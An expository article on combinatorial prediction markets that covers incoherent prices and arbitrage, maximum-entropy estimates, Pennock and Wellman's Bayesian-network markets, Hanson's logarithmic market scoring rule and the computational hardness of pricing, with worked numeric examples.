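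To prove that a set of bets on single events and pairs is an arbitrage, a trader who suspects the prices are incoherent must find the outcome in which the bets do worst, and this too is NP-hard in general. Kaski and colleagues proved that even when the prices are known to be coherent, it is still NP-hard to compute either the lowest or the highest chance they allow that at least one event happens.

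Quick tests can still find some errors. One test computes the variance of the number of events that happen, using the prices of the singles and pairs. A variance cannot be negative, so the prices in the example with every pair at $0 must be incoherent, because they give −0.75. The test can also miss errors. With each pair at $0.15, the variance is 0.15, but the prices are still incoherent because selling the singles and buying the pairs brings in $1.05 and requires a net payout of at most $1, which guarantees a profit of at least $0.05.

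### Picking one distribution by maximum entropy

An observer who wants a single joint forecast has to choose among the distributions that fit the prices. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed choosing the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the outcome. The entropy in bits is the sum over states of −p log₂ p, where p is the state's probability. It is 0 if one state is certain and 2 if four states are equally likely.

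With the Senate priced at $0.60 and the House at $0.50, the independent distribution has an entropy of 1.97 bits and the linked distribution has 1.36. The independent distribution always has the greatest entropy when the market lists only single events, so the method puts the chance of a sweep at 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30.

When pair parlays are priced as well, the method makes each state's probability proportional to a product of factors, one for each pair of events, as Schneidman, Still and colleagues show in *Network information and connected correlations*. Good, in *Maximum Entropy for Hypothesis Formulation, Especially for Multidimensional Contingency Tables*, described this as assuming no higher-order interaction. For three events, it means that the odds ratio between A and B is the same whether or not C happens. In the Ohio governorship example, the method puts the chance of winning all three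 at about 0.288. The prices limit that chance to between 0.25 and 0.30, so the estimate cannot be wrong by more than four cents.

The usual argument for maximum entropy is that it adds as few assumptions as possible to the evidence. *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, a study of nerve cells, uses it to avoid assuming interactions that nobody has measured.

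*Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) gives another argument for maximum entropy. Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the state that occurs. The average score of a maximum-entropy forecast then depends only on the expected values used to build it, so it is the same under every distribution that fits the prices. In the three-event case, a forecaster who gives 0.125 to every state loses 3 bits whatever happens. One who gives 0.25 to each of the four states with an even number of events loses only 2 bits if one of those states occurs, but the loss is unlimited if an odd number of events happens. Maximum entropy is cautious in this sense, but that doesn't make it likely to be the true distribution.

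The maximum-entropy estimate is misleading when the missing bets are the ones that would show how events depend on each other. If no parlay on the two chambers of Congress is priced, it treats the chambers as independent, although a national swing usually moves both. For the three events priced at 50 cents with each pair at 25 cents, it treats the events as independent and values the missing three-way parlay at 12.5 cents. The same prices also fit a case where the number of events that happen is always even, which makes the parlay worthless, and one where it is always odd, which makes the parlay worth 25 cents. Schneidman and colleagues found that in a parity example like this one, the pairs carry no information about how the events are linked and the triple carries a full bit.

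Adding events can reveal a hidden link. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) studies networks built from such parity rules. Suppose C happens when exactly one of A and B does, and a new event D happens when exactly one of B and C does. Then D always matches A, so a parlay on A and D trades at $0.50 instead of $0.25. Maximum entropy reproduces that link exactly, but prices on pairs of events still don't reveal the rule connecting A, B and C.

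The answer also depends on how the observer divides the outcomes into states. Suppose the observer splits "neither" into a narrow defeat and a heavy one, and the Senate and House prices stay the same. Spreading uncertainty over five states instead of four raises the estimated chance of a sweep from 0.30 to 0.34, although nobody has learned anything about the election.

Good proposed maximum entropy as a way to produce hypotheses for testing. Researchers who record nerve cells can test such hypotheses by observing the same cells repeatedly and counting how often each combination occurs. A particular election happens only once, so its combinations cannot be counted this way. The most direct test in a market is to list the missing parlay and see whether traders move its price away from the maximum-entropy value.

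## Can agreed independence replace the missing bets?

Maximum entropy fills in missing prices by a rule that the observer chooses. If the traders agree about which events affect which, their own beliefs may be a better guide. Pennock and Wellman showed in 2000 that such agreement can let a market with few bets replace a complete one, though only under narrow conditions. They took the idea from Bayesian networks, which artificial intelligence researchers use to store large joint distributions compactly.

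### Storing a joint distribution in a graph

The ten events "unemployment is above 5% in January" through "unemployment is above 5% in October" have 1,024 joint states. A forecaster might think that once February's result is known, January's doesn't change the probability for March. January and March are then conditionally independent given February. They are still related, because a high January makes a high February more likely, which makes a high March more likely.

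A Bayesian network draws each event as a point, with arrows leading to it from the events it directly depends on, called its parents. Once its parents' outcomes are known, each event must be independent of all other events earlier in the ordering. Each event also has a table with one probability for each combination of its parents' outcomes. In the unemployment example, the network is a chain. January has no parents and one table entry, and each of the other nine months has one parent and two entries, for a total of 1 + 9 × 2 = 19.

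Multiplying entries gives the probability of any state. If January has a 30% chance of being high, and a high month follows a high month 90% of the time, the chance of ten high months in a row starting in January is 0.30 × 0.90^9, or about 11.6%.

An event with q parents needs a table of 2^q entries. Fifty events with at most three parents each therefore need at most 400 numbers, compared with about 10^15 for an arbitrary joint distribution. If every event has all the earlier ones as parents, the tables contain the full chain of conditional bets, so the network doesn't reduce the number of entries.

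### One security for each entry

Pennock and Wellman first turned such a network into a market in *Toward a Market Model for Bayesian Inference* (1996), using simulated traders. For a conditional probability of 0.2, they created a consumer who valued a parlay on both events at 0.2 times the security on the condition and traded whenever prices departed from that ratio. Simulated arbitrageurs kept the prices consistent by exchanging a security on A for one on "A and B" plus one on "A and not B". In a test with four events, the prices settled within 0.001 of the network's probabilities.

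The test market had 21 goods, more than the 15 securities of a complete market on four events, so the method does not reduce the size of the market on networks that small. The test also left out disagreement, because only one simulated consumer had a view on each conditional probability. In the 2000 paper, Pennock and Wellman gave each trader a full set of beliefs and an attitude to risk.

That paper's market lists one conditional security for each entry in the network's tables. For the unemployment chain, it lists one security on January and two on each later month, one conditional on high unemployment the previous month and the other on low. That makes 19 securities, compared with the 1,023 a complete market needs. An observer can multiply their prices to get a probability for every state, but how good the result is depends on whether prices measure what traders believe and whether traders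 accept the network.

### What a price measures

The first assumption is not quite right. As the flood example showed, prices reveal risk-neutral probabilities, not beliefs. In symbols, a trader's risk-neutral probability for a state is

P_RN(state) = P(state) × u′(state) / (the sum of the same product over all states).

Here P is the trader's belief, and u′ is how much the trader would value an extra dollar in that state.

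Suppose a campaign worker thinks the party has a 60% chance of winning the Senate. They will have $100,000 if it wins and $50,000 if it loses, because a loss would cost them their job. If their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, an extra dollar is worth 1/wealth to them. Multiplying the probability of each outcome by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome gives 0.60/100,000 for a win and 0.40/50,000 for a loss. These are in the ratio 6 to 8, so the worker's risk-neutral probability of a win is 6/14, or about 43%.

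If the Senate security trades at $0.50, this person will sell it even though they believe it is worth $0.60, because the sale gives them extra money if they lose their job. After selling 20,000 securities, they will have $90,000 if the party wins and $60,000 if it loses. Their risk-neutral probability is then 50%, so they stop selling, and an observer would conclude that they think the Senate is a toss-up.

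Watching the trader for longer would not help, because if we double the probability of a state and halve the value of money in it, every choice the trader makes stays the same. A trader who believes the chance is 50% and has no job at stake would also stop at $0.50.

Kadane and Winkler's *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988) studies this problem by comparing three ways of eliciting an expert's probability: lotteries, promissory notes, and scoring rules, which pay according to how accurate the stated probability proves to be. All three recover the expert's belief if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the expert. If it isn't, and the expert has another stake in the event, any of the three can give a different number. Small payments don't remove the problem unless the expert's fortune is independent of the event, as Kadane and Winkler had explained in *De Finetti's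 Methods of Elicitation* (1987). The campaign worker, for example, would sell even a single security at $0.45.

Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, report that Kadane and Winkler called it "startling and unreasonable" that everyone's risk-neutral probabilities must agree in a complete market. Nau and McCardle did not see this as a problem, since risk-neutral probabilities are enough to describe how people trade. They are also the right numbers for valuing other contracts. In one of their examples, the interest rate is 8% and a security costs $20, paying $36 if the economy does well and $12 if it does badly. That price implies a 40% chance of a good economy. Someone who believes the chance is 50% should still use 40% to price a related contract, but would want to use 50% in a forecast.

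Recent work on the exchanges takes the same view. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) treats Polymarket's prices as risk-neutral probabilities, and *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) describes Kalshi's prices as a combination of information, beliefs, risk preferences and trading mechanics.

### Counting the equations

Pennock and Wellman's Proposition 1 applies to a market at equilibrium, where purchases match sales. If every trader's risk-neutral probabilities have the independencies shown in the network, all the traders agree on the risk-neutral probability of every state, as they would in a complete market.

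The proof works by counting equations. A joint distribution on ten events has 1,023 unknowns. The 19 prices give 19 equations, and the network's independencies give the rest. For example, the chance of a high March has four unknown values, one for each combination of January and February. The two March securities give the chance of a high March after a high February and after a low one. Under independence, neither chance depends on January, which gives two more equations, for a total of four.

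| Month | Combinations of earlier months | Equations from prices | Equations from independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| February | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| March | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| April | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| October | 512 | 2 | 510 |
| All ten months | 1,023 | 19 | 1,004 |

For the k-th event, with q parents, prices give 2^q equations and independence gives 2^q × (2^(k−1−q) − 1). The total is 2^(k−1) for any q, and summing over all M events gives 2^M − 1 equations.

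Any security added to the market therefore already has a price. If the exchange listed a parlay on ten high months, its price in the example above would be $0.116, and nobody would want to buy or sell any at that price. Pennock and Wellman call such a market "operationally complete". It has too few securities to produce every pattern of payments, but it supports all the trades that these traders want to make, so they share risk as well as they would in a complete market.

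### Which independencies survive trading

Traders may plausibly agree that January affects March only through February. Their risk-neutral probabilities are less likely to have the same property, because those change whenever a trade changes how much money a trader will have in each state.

Suppose a trader thinks two events are independent and each has a 50% chance. The trader will have $10,000 if neither happens, and $10,000 more for each one that does. The table compares two attitudes to risk. With logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth. With constant absolute risk aversion, a trader's wealth doesn't affect which gambles they accept, and in this example each additional $10,000 halves the value of an extra dollar.

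| State | Belief | Wealth | Value of an extra dollar (logarithmic) | Risk-neutral probability | Value of an extra dollar (constant aversion) | Risk-neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | $30,000 | 1/3 | 0.143 | 1/4 | 0.111 |
| A only | 0.25 | $20,000 | 1/2 | 0.214 | 1/2 | 0.222 |
| B only | 0.25 | $20,000 | 1/2 | 0.214 | 1/2 | 0.222 |
| Neither | 0.25 | $10,000 | 1 | 0.429 | 1 | 0.444 |

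With constant absolute risk aversion, each event has a risk-neutral probability of 1/3 and both together have 1/9, so the events are still independent. This is because each event halves the trader's marginal utility whether or not the other occurs. With logarithmic utility, each event has a risk-neutral probability of 0.357. The parlay would be worth 0.128 if these probabilities were independent, but the trader values it at 0.143. They would like to buy it at 13 cents even though they believe the events are independent.

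Proposition 5 uses this property. If all traders have constant absolute risk aversion and their beliefs have the independencies of a decomposable network, then the market built on that network is operationally complete. A network is decomposable if an arrow connects every two parents of the same event. The unemployment chain is decomposable because no month has more than one parent.

The condition matters when an event has several parents. Suppose A and B are independent and C depends on both. The network has six securities: one on A, one on B, and one on C for each of the four combinations of A and B. Betting on C given A and B makes a person's wealth depend on A and B jointly, which can link the two events in that person's risk-neutral probabilities. Adding an arrow from A to B makes the network decomposable, but the market then has seven securities and is complete. In larger networks,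 the extra arrows can increase the number of securities exponentially, though the total may still be far below 2^M − 1. Pennock and Xia (2012) found a similar restriction for automated market makers that store their prices in a network, in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*.

The proof also assumes that traders' existing finances don't link distant events. A company that would go bankrupt only if unemployment were high in both January and October breaks this assumption, and it is also the kind of trader most likely to want to bet on an unusual combination.

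Few people feel the same about a $1,000 gamble with $5,000 in the bank as they would with $5 million. The assumption matters less if the bets are small and the trader's wealth doesn't otherwise depend on the events, because an extra dollar is then worth nearly the same to the trader in every state, and risk-neutral probabilities are close to beliefs. Pennock and Wellman thought these conditions unrealistic for a market whose purpose is to move wealth between states. They are more realistic for people who bet $50 on an election, although a few large traders may influence the price more than those people do.

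### Disagreement can create dependence

Pennock and Wellman report that if traders have logarithmic utility, even a market built on decomposable independencies that everyone accepts will not always be operationally complete. Disagreement between traders matters, as does the wealth effect in the table above. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that with logarithmic utility, the price equals the wealth-weighted average belief. This holds for every state in a complete market if traders' wealth doesn't otherwise depend on the events, and averaging different beliefs can destroy an independence that every trader accepts.

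Suppose two equally rich traders both think that A and B are independent, but one gives each event a 10% chance and the other gives each a 90% chance. Their average for each event is 50%, which would put a parlay on both at $0.25 if the events were independent. But the traders' own probabilities for the parlay are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. The higher figure makes sense to an onlooker who doesn't know which trader is the better forecaster, because if A happens, the trader who gave 90% was probably right, which makes B more likely too.

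Pennock and Wellman's *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (1997) shows that if traders have constant absolute risk aversion, the price of a single security is instead a geometric average of their beliefs, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, with more weight on traders who tolerate more risk. In this example, the geometric average gives each of the four states a probability of 25%, which preserves independence. Their *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (1999) proves that this rule preserves the independencies of any decomposable network on which everyone agrees, but not those of networks in general. For example, if C depends on both A and B, the rule can make A and B dependent.

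The same paper has a more general impossibility result. No rule for combining beliefs can preserve every agreed independence between two events while also leaving a unanimous forecast unchanged, preventing any one person from determining the result, and making the relative odds of two states depend only on the probabilities people give to those two states. A market is also a way of combining beliefs, so Pennock and Wellman suspected that agreement on true independencies would often not be enough, but they had no formal proof for markets. They later wrote in *Graphical Models for Groups* (2005) that "most of our results are negative". Except in fairly restrictive settings, building a market around agreed independencies may not help traders share risk, because the independencies visible in their behaviour change as they trade.

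### When the network is wrong

Even traders who meet all these conditions need a network that matches their beliefs. In the unemployment market, 1,004 of the 1,023 equations come from the network. If the designer has left out an arrow, traders may have no way to show that it belongs there.

The parity example, in which an even number of the three events always happens, is such a case. Suppose the designer arranges the events in a chain, so that A affects B and B affects C. The market lists A, B given A, B given not A, C given B, and C given not B, and all five trade at $0.50. A trader who knows the rule agrees with every price, so they have no reason to trade. The observer multiplies the prices and, as with maximum entropy, gets three independent coin flips. Because the prices are coherent and stable, the observer sees no sign of a mistake.

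The trader can use the rule once A settles. If A happens, C will happen exactly when B doesn't, so the trader can sell C given B at $0.50, knowing it is worthless. The price then falls and the link becomes visible, but part of the joint forecast has come too late to be useful. If all three events settle on the same day, the prices never reflect the link.

Pennock and Wellman sketched a way for traders to build the network themselves. The market opens with a security on each single event. Any trader who would want to buy or sell A given B at the current price of A opens a market in that conditional security, and can withdraw it later if they no longer want to trade it. The process ends when nobody wants to open or close a market, and they argued that the market's structure should then match the independencies in all the traders' risk-neutral probabilities.

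The procedure works for the Senate and House securities, priced at $0.60 and $0.50. A trader who believes the linked distribution thinks the party has an 83% chance of winning the House if it wins the Senate, so they would open a market in that conditional security to buy it at $0.50.

The process fails in the parity case. With all three events at $0.50, the trader who knows the rule checks B given A, C given A, and C given B, and values each at exactly $0.50. The trader therefore opens no markets, and the process ends with three single-event securities and a joint forecast of three independent coin flips. This structure doesn't match the trader's beliefs, contrary to what Pennock and Wellman expected.

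The obvious fix is to allow bets with more than one condition. The trader would then open a market in C given both A and B, and sell it at any price above zero. With ten events there are 29,524 possible bets, since a bet can require each earlier event to happen, require it not to happen, or leave it out. The exchange would have to list only the ones that somebody asked for. Pennock and Wellman suggested charging a fee for opening a market, so that traders would open one only if the link were worth more to them than the fee.

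The trader also needs someone to take the other side. An offer to sell C given A and B at $0.50, in a market nobody else had thought to open, strongly suggests that the seller knows something. As in Hanson's case of the single informed trader, sensible people would refuse the bet, and the new market would have no trades.

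## How does a single market maker accept bets on any combination?

The trader who knew the parity rule had a profitable bet to offer, but no sensible trader would accept it. Most combinations of events have a similar problem, because a buyer needs a seller who wants to trade the same security at the same time, and ten events give 1,023 single-event securities and parlays. Hanson calls this the thin market problem. Leaving an offer open doesn't solve it, because someone may accept the offer only after news has made it a bad deal for the trader who made it. Traders therefore gather in a few popular securities and ignore the rest.

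Hanson also points out that one side's winnings are the other side's losses, so once people have insured themselves against the risks they face, they have no good reason to bet against each other. A subsidy deals with both problems. An operator who wants a forecast puts up money for informed traders to win, and a program takes the other side of every bet. Hanson's program does this for all combinations at once, using a method that statisticians had developed for questioning a single expert.

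### Paying one forecaster to be honest

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If the operator pays $100 times the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, an honest answer of 70% earns $58 on average. Answering 100% earns $70, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. A scoring rule, which sets the payment for each forecast and outcome, is proper if no other answer earns more on average than the true belief. It is strictly proper if every other answer earns less. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952.

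Good's rule pays a constant plus b times the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. With b = $100, and the constant set so that an answer of 50% earns nothing, a forecaster who believes 70% faces these payments:

| Answer | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $18.23 | −$22.31 | $6.07 |
| 70% | $33.65 | −$51.08 | $8.23 |
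| 90% | $58.78 | −$160.94 | −$7.14 |

A scoring rule needs only one forecaster, so it works even when few people trade. With several forecasters, the operator has to pay each of them and ends up with forecasts that disagree. Hanson found the research on merging such forecasts mostly discouraging, for reasons like the impossibility result in the previous section.

### Passing one forecast from trader to trader

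Hanson's market scoring rule keeps a single public forecast that anyone may replace at any time. Once the result is known, each trader receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. Traders can't change the old forecast's score, so they still do best by reporting what they believe.

Suppose the forecast starts at 50%, Ana raises it to 70%, and Ben then lowers it to 60%. If the event happens, Ana gains $33.65, Ben loses $15.42, and the operator pays the difference of $18.23. If it doesn't happen, Ana loses $51.08, Ben gains $28.77, and the operator keeps $22.31. Either way, the operator's gain or loss depends only on the starting and final forecasts, however many traders come in between, because each trader in effect pays off the one before.

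*An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) proved that only a mechanism of this kind always makes honesty a trader's best strategy and never lets a trader gain by splitting one trade into several.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) is a market scoring rule that uses Good's logarithmic score. Traders can buy and sell securities instead of editing probabilities, with the same effect. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2013) showed in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning* that, under mild conditions, a market based on a strictly proper scoring rule has an equivalent market that sells securities, and every trader makes the same profit in both markets whatever the outcome.

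Let q_i be the number of securities on state i that traders hold, each paying $1 if that state occurs. The LMSR's cost function is

C(q) = b × ln(the sum over all states of e^(q_i/b)).

A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a tiny amount of the security on state i is

p_i = e^(q_i/b) / (the sum of the same term over all states).

These prices are always positive and add up to 1, so they form a joint distribution. The price of a parlay is the sum of the prices of the states in which it pays, so the program can quote a price for a parlay that nobody has traded, and its quotes are always coherent.

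Suppose the program opens the Senate and House market with all four states at $0.25 and b = $100. A trader thinks the party has a 40% chance of winning both chambers. Buying n securities on "both" raises their price to e^(n/100)/(e^(n/100) + 3), which reaches $0.40 when e^(n/100) = 2, or n = 69.3. These securities cost 100 × ln(5/4) = $22.31 in total, or about 32 cents each, because the price climbs from 25 to 40 cents during the purchase.

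If the party wins both chambers, the trader collects $69.31, for a net gain of $47.00. Otherwise, the trader loses $22.31. If 0.40 is the right probability, the average gain is 0.40 × 69.31 − 22.31 = $5.41. Buying more would reduce this average, since each further security would cost more than the 40 cents it returns on average.

The purchase also changes the prices of securities the trader didn't buy. The prices of the other three states fall to $0.20 each, so the Senate and House securities both rise from $0.50 to $0.60, and the probability of winning the Senate given the House rises from 0.50 to 0.667. If an exchange ran these markets separately, someone would have to notice the link and trade in each one.

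The trader may not agree with these side effects. If their full belief is 0.40 for "both", 0.40 for "neither" and 0.10 for each of the other two states, they can expect another $13.86 from correcting the remaining prices. In general, as Abernethy and colleagues note in their work on maximum-entropy markets, the expected profit is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the old prices are from the trader's belief p and equals the sum over states of p × ln(p/price).

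### A bet with a condition

Suppose another trader accepts the 60% chance of winning the House but thinks the party's chance of winning the Senate if it wins the House is 80%, not 66.7%. Using the swap that Hanson described, this trader exchanges 51.1 House securities for 69.3 parlays on both chambers, with no cash involved. If the party wins both chambers, the trader gains 69.3 − 51.1 = $18.2. If it wins only the House, the trader loses $51.1. If it loses the House, all the securities in the swap are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. If the 60% and 80% estimates are right, the trader gains $2.62 on average.

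| | At the start | After the parlay trade | After the conditional trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chambers | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Senate only | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| House only | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(Senate) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| P(House) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| P(Senate given House) | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.80 |

The chance of winning the House stays at 0.60. Under the LMSR, a trader's profit in any state is b × ln(new price/old price). A conditional bet makes no profit or loss in the states where its condition fails, so the prices of those states can't change. Here those states are "Senate only" and "neither", whose prices still add up to 0.40, leaving 0.60 for the House. The chance of winning the Senate rises because the bet raises the price of winning both chambers.

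The argument depends on the fact that the logarithmic score uses only the probability given to the state that occurs. Brier's quadratic rule of 1950, the other classic proper rule, also uses the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. Under the quadratic rule, a conditional bet that raised P(Senate given House) to 0.80 would lower the chance of winning the House from 0.60 to about 0.57, although the trader had expressed no opinion about the House. Hanson showed that the logarithmic rule is the only one under which a conditional bet never changes the probability of its condition.

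The LMSR also leaves other conditional forecasts unchanged. If the market included the Ohio governorship, the conditional trade would not change the party's chance of winning Ohio given that it wins both chambers, or given that it loses the House. Someone who specializes in how two events are related can therefore bet on that relationship without changing much of what other specialists have contributed.

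The trader has to deposit enough to cover the worst case, which is $51.08. If the same trader also lowers the market's chance of winning the Senate given a loss in the House from 0.50 to 0.40, that second bet can lose $22.31. The House result cancels one of the two bets, so they can't both lose, and the $51.08 deposit covers both. *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015) describes a public forecasting market on science and technology that accounted for such overlaps, so traders could reuse money already deposited.

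### What the operator can lose

Because each trader pays off the previous one, the operator's total loss is b × ln(final price/opening price) for the state that occurs. The final price can't exceed 1. If all N states open at the same price of 1/N, the loss is at most b × ln N. With M yes/no events there are 2^M states, so the limit is

b × ln(2^M) = b × M × ln 2.

With b = $100, the limit is $69 for one event, $139 for two, $693 for ten and $3,466 for fifty. The fifty-event market has about 10^15 states, but each added event adds only $69 to the operator's risk, however many trades take place. (Computing prices over that many states is a separate difficulty.)

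The operator's maximum loss would be the same without parlays. If traders can buy only the single-event securities, the LMSR's cost function for two events is the sum of two cost functions, one for the Senate and one for the House. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017) calls this arrangement a sum of independent LMSRs. Each of these market makers can lose up to b × ln 2, so fifty of them have the same combined limit of $3,466 as one that accepts every combination.

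An operator who already knows something about how the events are linked can reduce the expected loss. Hanson showed that if the opening prices are the operator's honest beliefs, and traders eventually discover the exact state, the loss averages b times the entropy of those prices (using natural logarithms). With the earlier prices of 0.45 for "both", 0.15 for "Senate only", 0.05 for "House only" and 0.35 for "neither", the average loss is $116, compared with $137 for separate markets opening at 0.60 and 0.50. However, the maximum loss is higher, because the operator could lose $300 if the party wins only the House.

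The parameter b also controls how far a trade moves the price. With b = $1,000, raising the parlay from 0.25 to 0.40 costs $223 instead of $22.31, and the operator can lose ten times as much. With b = $10, the same move costs only $2.23. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* proves that for a wide class of market makers, not only the LMSR, the operator must risk a larger loss to make prices respond more slowly to trades.

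The operator normally has to choose b before knowing how many traders will come. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) describes this as a serious obstacle on sites where users create their own markets. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) instead studies market makers that adjust during trading.

Popular single events attract enough trading to do without the subsidy, but rarely traded combinations don't. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that Kalshi and Polymarket now use order books, which match traders' own offers to buy and sell. Polymarket previously used an automated market maker, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the change as typical of prediction markets once trading volume grows.

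### Market makers for a shorter list of bets

An operator may prefer to offer a limited list of securities and design a market maker for it. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan set out requirements for such a market maker. A purchase should cost the same whether the trader makes it all at once or in parts. Every security should always have a price, and buying a security should never lower its price. No trade should guarantee a profit. A trader with enough money should be able to move the prices as close as they like to any expected payments they believe in.

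They proved that a program meets all these conditions only if it uses a convex cost function, meaning that each further purchase of a security costs at least as much as the one before. Its prices must also be able to approach every coherent combination of prices, and must always stay coherent. With the Senate at $0.60 and the House at $0.50, for example, the program must let traders push the parlay's price anywhere between $0.10 and $0.50, but not outside that range.

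Restricting prices further would expose the operator to unlimited losses. If a program never quoted the Senate security above $0.95, traders could buy unlimited numbers at that price once the party had clearly won and collect $1 on each. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* proves that this risk exists whenever prices can't reach the payments of every possible outcome.

The same work describes a market on where a falling satellite will land. A position on the globe has three coordinates, each between −1 and 1, and the market offers one security per coordinate, which pays $1 plus the coordinate's value. There are infinitely many landing points, but the operator's loss can't exceed an amount fixed in advance. The prices show only the expected value of each coordinate. A trader who thinks the satellite will hit one of the two poles, with equal chances for each, would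 set all three prices at $1, and so would a trader who thinks every landing point is equally likely.

Abernethy, Kutty and their co-authors instead proposed exponential-family markets, in which the market maker always holds a full joint distribution. It uses the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the current prices of the listed securities, and derives the cost function from it. The method gives simple formulas even when the outcome is a number with infinitely many possible values. For example, one security that pays the number and another that pays its square are enough to reveal its mean and variance.

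Like any maximum-entropy estimate, the program's distribution includes assumptions that did not come from the traders. For example, if only the Senate and House securities are listed, it makes the outcomes in the two chambers independent.

### What it means to elicit a belief

A scoring rule elicits a quantity if a forecaster earns the most on average by reporting its true value. Scoring rules can elicit expected payments, and therefore probabilities, which are the expected payments of $1 securities. They can't elicit every quantity. Frongillo and Waggoner recall that a quantity can be elicited only if, whenever two distributions share the same value of it, every mixture of them shares that value too.

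The condition rules out asking directly how strongly two events depend on each other. One measure of dependence is covariance, P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B), which is zero for independent events. It is zero for both of the traders in the previous section who thought A and B were independent but disagreed about how likely they were. An equal mixture of their beliefs has a covariance of 0.41 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.16, so no scoring rule can elicit covariance by asking for a single number. A market can still calculate it by eliciting P(A), P(B) and P(A and B) separately, so it needs the parlay on A and B even if dependence is the only thing being measured.

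A trader does best by reporting honestly only if they are risk-neutral, trade once and have enough money. Abernethy, Kutty and their co-authors worked out what happens when a trader dislikes risk. For example, the trader who believed that the party had a 40% chance of winning both chambers might have constant absolute risk aversion with a coefficient of 0.01, which means they would refuse a coin flip to win $100 or lose $50. With b = $100, they buy half as many securities as a risk-neutral trader would and stop when the price reaches about 0.32. With b = $1,000, they stop at about 0.26. Raising b makes the market steadier, but moving the price then takes more traders or less risk-averse ones.

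Lack of money has a similar effect. With b = $100, a trader who has $10 can raise a price from 0.25 to only about 0.32. Extreme forecasts are especially expensive. A trader who raises an event's price from 50% to 99% risks $391 for a profit of $68 if the event happens, and no amount of money can raise the price to exactly 100%. A trader who plans to come back may also do better by hiding information at first, which the scoring rule doesn't address.

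Even honest traders may not combine their knowledge. If each one replaces the current price with their own belief, the final forecast is just the last trader's opinion. Abernethy, Kutty and their co-authors considered traders who instead treat the price as evidence. Suppose the price is 0.50 and summarises four earlier samples of data, and a new trader's sample of the same size points to 0.60. The new trader should move the price only to 0.52, the average of all five samples. This calculation requires knowing how many people have traded, so the researchers recommended that the market display the count.

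## Can the prices be computed when there are many events?

The LMSR is useful only if the program can calculate its prices. Computing each price means adding up a term for every state. This is easy with ten events but impractical with fifty, when there are about 10^15 terms. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of bets, but there is strong evidence that none works for bets in general.

### Why pricing amounts to counting

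An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, such as a valid three-colouring of a map. The corresponding #P (pronounced "sharp P") problem is to count the solutions. A task is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in #P. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because anyone who knows the number of colourings also knows whether there is one.

Computing an exact LMSR price can be as hard as counting the states in which a security pays. In a newly opened market where all eight states have the same price, a security that pays $1 in five of them costs 62.5 cents. The exact price of a bet on a complicated condition therefore gives the number of states that satisfy it. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) that LMSR pricing is #P-hard even if every bet involves only two events.

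Their proof represents the complicated condition with purchases of simple securities. Suppose there are three events and two securities, one that pays if A or B happens and one that pays if B or C happens. Buying b × ln 8 of a security multiplies the weight of every state in which it pays by 8. After a trader buys that many of both, the five states that satisfy both conditions each have a weight of 64, the two that satisfy one condition each have a weight of 8, and the last state still has a weight of 1, for a total of 337. Dividing by 64 and rounding down gives 5, the number of states that satisfy both conditions.

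With b = $100, the two purchases cost 100 × ln(337/8) = $374.06, so the trader can work out the total from the cost. The same method works for any number of events and any list of two-part conditions. Counting the states that satisfy such a list is #P-hard, so calculating the cost must be too. Selling a parlay on A and B is equivalent to buying a security that pays if either event fails, so the result also applies to two-event parlays.

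Pricing bets on rankings is just as hard. A race with ten horses has about 3.6 million possible finishing orders. Chen and her co-authors showed that LMSR pricing is #P-hard whether traders bet on places ("A finishes third") or on comparisons ("A beats B").

These results concern the worst case. If traders have bet only on single events, for example, every parlay's price is the product of single-event prices. The hard cases arise when many overlapping bets link the events.

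### Matching orders can be easier

Before accepting a set of orders, an operator who only matches traders' orders with each other must find the outcome in which that set would cost the most. For bets on horses' places, this is the assignment of horses to places with the largest total payment, which a computer can find quickly. Computing LMSR prices instead requires a sum over all the assignments, which is #P-hard to compute.

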